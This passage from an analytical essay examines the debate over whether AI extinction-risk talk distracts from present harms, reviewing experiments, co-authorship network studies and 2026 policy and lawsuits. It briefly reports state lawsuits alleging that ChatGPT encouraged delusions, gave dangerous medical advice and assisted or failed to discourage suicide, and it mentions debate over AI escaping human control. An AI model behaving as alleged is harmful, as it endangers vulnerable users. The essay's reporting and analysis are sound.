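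The paper compares the influence of AI executives with that of tobacco and energy companies, which also dominated policy debates, usually by playing down the risks of their products. The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds because an AI company can warn about its next model while playing down the faults of the one on sale, an option cigarette companies didn't have.

There is little evidence on how companies frame the discussion. In February 2024, Google's chief executive called the biased and historically inaccurate pictures from its Gemini image generator "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline. So a company will talk about a present harm that embarrasses it, but one episode is weak evidence of what the industry tells lawmakers in private.

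Bender addressed her title to policymakers, so the effect on policy matters most to her case, and the examples there count against her. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Newsom worried about the burden on the state's AI companies, but he also argued that the bill overlooked the risks of smaller, specialised models, an argument close to Bender's own objection to the pause.

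Swoboda and colleagues reject the second premise too, arguing that attention is not always zero-sum and that rules for current systems may also reduce future risks. They concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, someone worried about current systems might spend money on removing bias from training data, which someone worried about extinction might think achieves nothing.

### An experiment on readers

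Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction argument on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which cites an article by Hanna and Bender as one source of the argument. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were, or how great their impact would be, though not every experiment included all three ratings.

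The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first study, they made people rate AI as more capable of causing those harms too, by 0.18 points. In the third, participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

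One result fits the distraction argument. In the second study, people who had read the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After adjustment for the many hypotheses in the study, the p-value, which is the chance of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The third study instead estimated a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. The third study deserves more weight because it had 4,800 participants instead of 3,000, and each rated every statement instead of one per category. But it was not an exact repeat, because half the people in the second study were British and everyone in the third was recruited in the United States.

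A bigger limitation is that Hoes and Gilardi measured the opinions of ordinary people just after they read a few headlines. Bender was addressing lawmakers, who have limited time and hear from lobbyists for months. A legislator can remain as worried about discrimination as before and still spend the whole session on a bill about extinction.

When the study came out, Arvind Narayanan, who had made the distraction argument himself in 2023, also distinguished individual opinion from the coalitions that influence policy. He wrote that he had been wrong about both and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought the AI ethics and AI safety camps had often benefited from each other's efforts since Biden's executive order, even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

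### What governments and funders did

Swoboda and colleagues also rely on evidence from 2023 about searches and grants, which is now mostly of historical interest. Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" were higher after attention to existential risk rose that spring than before. In a statistical model of searches since January 2022, a rise of one standard deviation in interest in existential risk was associated with a rise of 0.4 standard deviations in searches for Bender herself. Later in the year, though, searches for her were slightly below their earlier level. The model also linked interest in existential risk to a fall in searches for copyright. It could easily have left out other causes of all these changes.

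Critics of the letter did not lose their funding either. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1.1 million over two years, after a 2021 grant of $1 million over three years. Foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so the 2023 grant is weak evidence about whether their priorities changed more slowly.

The best evidence for Bender's side in 2023 comes from the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and only one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said existing international and national processes were the best place to deal with present harms. This division of labour is sensible if those processes work, but it gave little reason for reassurance to critics who feared that governments would set such harms aside.

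By late 2026, American states were suing over present harms from AI. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, following a suit by Florida in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". The states are trying to hold the company responsible for a product already on sale, as the DAIR authors had wanted.

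The Future of Life Institute has worked on similar harms. In March 2026, Florida's governor directed state agencies to work with the institute on a training course for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps.

In early December 2026, Transformer counted three major proposals in Congress to regulate frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, none of which is law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, while Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Bender's supporters could call these bills the distraction she predicted because, like the pause, they would probably miss the harm that smaller systems do. But none of the three would override stronger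 state laws, and the states sued without waiting for Congress.

Congress might have passed a law against, for example, discrimination by hiring software if the pause letter had not been published, though there is no way to test this. But the suits and the executive order are evidence against the strongest version of the distraction argument, that officials who hear about extinction have no time left for anything else.

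## The divide between AI ethics and AI safety

Narayanan remarked on the two camps' unwillingness to work together, which predates the pause letter. Bender's essay and the DAIR statement made the dispute better known. Later researchers cite the statement and an article Bender co-wrote in August 2023. Nobody has shown that any of these texts widened the divide.

### Before 2023

More than six years before Bender's essay, Crawford and Calo (2016), in *There is a blind spot in AI research*, argued that fears about future AI were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use. They had helped to organise four White House workshops on AI that year. They complained that hospitals and courts were adopting AI without an agreed way to measure its lasting effects on people. As one example, they cited a finding by the news organisation ProPublica that software that judges used to predict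 reoffending was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag black defendants as white ones.

In another example, a model for predicting complications of pneumonia recommended sending patients with asthma home, although asthma puts them at high risk. The hospital automatically sent such patients to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the records of people who had needed further care. An AI safety researcher could use the same example, since the model learned the pattern in its data instead of what the doctors wanted.

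Crawford and Calo were milder than Bender. They called thought experiments, including those about superhuman AI, valuable but insufficient. They asked funders to invest more in studying AI's social effects.

The argument was much harsher by November 2022, when Gebru attacked effective altruism in WIRED's *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*. The movement tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible, and many of its members had concluded that preventing an AI apocalypse was the world's most pressing problem. Gebru argued that its wealthy backers were funding the race to build harmful systems as well as drawing attention away from the harm. Musk, Peter Thiel and others had committed $1 billion to OpenAI, whose GPT-3 then set off a race to build larger models. Anthropic, which called itself an AI safety company, had raised $704 million in 2021,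 mostly from billionaires linked to the movement.

These sums are good evidence that people worried about AI safety helped to pay for two leading labs. They are weaker evidence that the race depended on their money, because Google was funding its own large language models in the same years. When Gebru and her co-authors attacked longtermism four months later, they were extending an argument she had already published.

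### How the argument spread in 2023

Bender's essay quickly attracted readers and criticism. On the mailing list where Rehm recommended it, Stephen Young replied that it was "yet another ill-informed ivory tower fluff piece".

She was also one of several people who made the distraction argument that week. Computing's *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash* reported that Narayanan had made "a similar point". In VentureBeat's *Open letter calling for AI pause shines light on fierce debate*, Joanna Bryson, who works on AI and ethics at the Hertie School in Berlin, called the letter "more BS libertarianism". Bryson wanted safe products rather than an arbitrary slowdown.

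In May, the Center for AI Safety published a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and hundreds of industry leaders signed it. Bryson called this one "openly regulatory interference", according to *Measuring the Machine*. In June, Nature published an editorial against talk of an AI doomsday. A week later, the Washington Post quoted critics who thought such claims "sound closer to a religion than research", as Price reports.

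In July, Lazar and Nelson (2023) made the more specific complaint, in *AI safety on whose terms?*, that the big AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from current systems. This complaint is easier to test than a claim about public attention, because researchers could compare a company's spending on safety research with its spending on those teams.

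Bender and Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, answered the May statement in August with a Scientific American article, "AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype", which the magazine later printed as "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction". They cite wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and software that helps employers underpay workers. They call the commitments that AI companies made to President Biden that summer "toothless".

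The article gives a fuller explanation of how hype might reach lawmakers than the press accounts of Bender's March essay did. In its account, a company publishes research that outsiders cannot check, "AI doomers" cite it as a reason to fear all-powerful machines, and regulators turn their attention to "imaginary scenarios". Hanna and Bender give two examples of such research, the "Sparks" paper and OpenAI's technical reports on GPT-4. These were the sources FLI had cited to show that AI was becoming human-competitive.

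Bender and other critics were right in 2023 that outsiders could not tell whether GPT-4 solved problems missing from its training data, because OpenAI would not describe the data. Newer models have since helped prove previously unproved results, which is hard to reconcile with the article's claim that language models cannot reason. The wrongful arrests and underpaid workers that these critics cite are still real harms.

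This article has the clearest documented influence on later research, because Hoes and Gilardi cite it as a source of the distraction argument they tested. Ienca's journal article *Don't pause giant AI for the wrong reasons* (2023) lists the DAIR statement among its references. In the extended abstract of a paper on the divide, Thorin Bristow, Luke Thorburn and Diana Acosta-Navas write that the exchange over the pause letter "brought broader attention" to tensions between the two communities.

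Bender's influence on policy can only be inferred. Britain's House of Lords, for example, warned that apocalyptic concerns must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The warning closely resembles Bender's title, but the Lords could have taken the idea from Nature, Narayanan or anyone else who had made the same point since 2016.

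### One field or two

In July 2023, Bender objected to journalists' questions about a "schism" between AI safety and AI ethics. In a piece that OODA Loop excerpts, she defined a schism as "something that once was a whole and now is broken apart" and wrote that the two had never been a whole. She described the safety side as making noise about "fantasies" of all-powerful AI and the ethics side as addressing actual harm.

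The history supports Bender's point that AI safety and AI ethics were never one group. AI safety grew out of the work of philosophers such as Nick Bostrom and a 2016 list of technical problems, while AI ethics drew on critical theory and the social study of technology. AI ethics itself may not be a single field. An essay in Public Seminar (2024) calls it "more of an amalgamation of different perspectives". But groups with separate origins can still work together, so Bender's point does not settle whether these two should.

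Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, argue that they should. They think the main disagreement is about how likely AI is to escape human control, and that this causes many of the other disagreements, such as how to divide money and whether to trust the other side's motives. The two groups also differ in their values, as AI safety researchers tend to want to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while AI ethics researchers give priority to those who already bear most of the harm. But both groups think that technology companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously, and both support many of the same policies.

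Bristow and colleagues accept the critics' suspicion that talk of extinction helps AI companies recruit, attract investment and look responsible, and that well-meaning academics can therefore serve corporate interests by accident. They recommend that each side acknowledge when the other is right. They withheld several references and the names of people who had commented on drafts because the quarrel was so bitter.

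Others also wanted less hostility. The Carnegie Council article *Silicon Valley is knowingly violating ethical AI principles* (2023) complained that people who should be "natural allies" were fighting each other. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why No One Wants AI Ethics Anymore* put more of the blame on the ethicists, arguing that mocking phrases such as "stochastic parrot" led outsiders to dismiss even their good arguments. That is plausible, though the grants, lawsuits and laws since 2023 suggest that many people still listened to the ethicists.

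Anthony Aguirre of FLI took a different view in Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*. He advised people to name each concern precisely instead of stretching the word "safety" to cover them all: "If you're talking about deepfakes, talk about deepfakes." Bender makes a similar complaint about the term "artificial intelligence".

### Who works with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) tried to measure the divide. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on AI safety or AI ethics. They labelled a paper pure safety or pure ethics if all its keywords came from the safety list or the ethics list, and mixed otherwise. They classified authors by their papers in the same way, then built a network linking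 co-authors among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

Their main measure is homophily, the share of links that join two people from the same camp. It was 83.1%, well above the roughly 50% expected if authors in the pure safety and pure ethics groups, which are similar in size, had chosen partners at random.

But the 83.1% seems to exclude mixed authors, who make up 51% of the network. Roytburg and Miller also report homophily of 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers, and the three figures fit together exactly if links to mixed authors are not counted. So people who publish on only one subject mostly write with others like themselves, but about half of the regular authors have published on both. The "mixed" label is loose, though, since it requires only a single keyword from the other list.

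Roytburg and Miller also looked at who connects the two camps. The shortest path between two researchers is the chain of co-authors that links them in the fewest steps. Of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors, 58.0% ran through the best-connected 1% of authors, or about 46 people. Because prolific authors lie on many paths in any network, the researchers kept the same network and shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random for comparison. The top 1% were still on 52.9% of the paths, so only about five percentage points are related to the divide.

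The researchers call the connection fragile because the top 1%'s share fell to zero when they removed the 100 best-connected authors, but the same thing happened with shuffled labels. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% after shuffling, which is a better sign of separation.

None of this can show that the 2023 dispute caused the gap, because Roytburg and Miller put all six years of papers into one network, and about a third of those papers date from before 2023. Testing for an effect would require comparing separate networks from before and after the pause letter. Even then, it would be hard to separate the effect of the dispute from the effect of ChatGPT, which arrived a few months before the letter. The number of papers a year rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024, so many of the later authors were probably new to the subject.

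Roytburg and Miller suggest that the distraction argument helps keep the camps apart, as does engineers' complaint that calls for "justice" are too vague to build into a system. They did not test either explanation. Separate conferences, departments and funders could produce the same pattern without hostility between the camps.

AI ethics and AI safety researchers now write about more similar topics. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers by turning each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The two sets grew more similar over the years, mainly because safety papers moved towards ethics. Some of this change may be in style, since researchers increasingly write with the same AI tools. Still, both camps now study misleading benchmarks, unexplained decisions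 and weak regulation, though often for different reasons. Ethics researchers mostly want regulation to settle who is liable, while safety researchers more often want it to make systems reliable.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think that confrontation can expose hidden assumptions, but that hasty blog posts and social media exchanges tend to harden divisions. Bender's essay began as a Twitter thread, so the warning might apply to it, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh don't measure whether such exchanges harden divisions.

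### Bender since 2023

Bender has not moved towards the AI safety camp. *The AI Con*, her 2025 book with Hanna, begins with a US Senate forum in late 2023 at which Senator Chuck Schumer asked everyone for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI will kill us all. Answers ranged from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna call such estimates "fantasy" and think they let powerful people imagine themselves as heroes while "turning away from the very real threats to actual people".

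They contrast the forum with two arrests in Detroit. In 2020, police arrested Robert Williams in front of his young daughters after face recognition software wrongly matched his driving licence to a video of a theft. In 2023, police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for eleven hours after a similar error. Both are Black, as are most people known to have been falsely matched in this way.

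The arrests are a serious present harm, but the forum is weak evidence that talk of doom displaces concern about them. The forum was the eighth in a series, civil rights groups attended, and Schumer wrote afterwards that AI posed "both immediate and long-term risks". Bender and Hanna have a better case against the estimates themselves, since a range from 0 to 90% suggests that the experts had no agreed method for making them.

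In a February 2026 lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, Bender went beyond regulation and urged humanities scholars to resist calls to use AI in their teaching and research. That month she and Hanna told El País that readers imagine a mind behind AI text when there are only numbers, according to the headline listed on Bender's *Media* page. When the BBC asked her in April why AI companies wanted people to fear their products, she described "this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). She made nearly the same charge against FLI in 2023, although the companies' claims are much better supported now.

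### Common ground in 2026

The two camps were never as far apart on policy as their language suggests. In *Finding an Alternate Way Forward with AI*, published in Communications of the ACM, Gebru says that tech companies should have to prove their products harmless, as makers of food, toys and medicine do, and that society has to "slow them down". FLI's letter also put the burden of proof on developers. The camps disagreed mainly about which products and harms that burden should cover.

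In November 2026, nonprofits including the consumer group Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026), the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Bender has long argued that such warnings help to sell the product, but the plaintiffs are using them against the companies. The suit combines consumer law, which Kapoor and Narayanan had recommended, with a fear they thought overblown. It draws on arguments from both research communities and targets an opponent they share, but it isn't evidence that they are cooperating.

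The same month, the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 extinction statement, organised another that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). Gebru had criticised the same company in 2022 for building harmful models in the name of safety. But the signatories include accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster, as well as safety researchers and FLI's Max Tegmark, so they probably agree on little besides their opposition to Anthropic.

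FLI's work with Florida on AI companion apps shows that an organisation concerned about extinction can also work on present harms. The work does not centre on opposing anyone, but FLI is cooperating with a state government, not with Bender's colleagues.

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI is a more direct attempt to bring the researchers together. Roytburg and Miller presented their study at its second conference, in 2026. They praised it for trying to unite the camps, but noted that its call for papers still tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.
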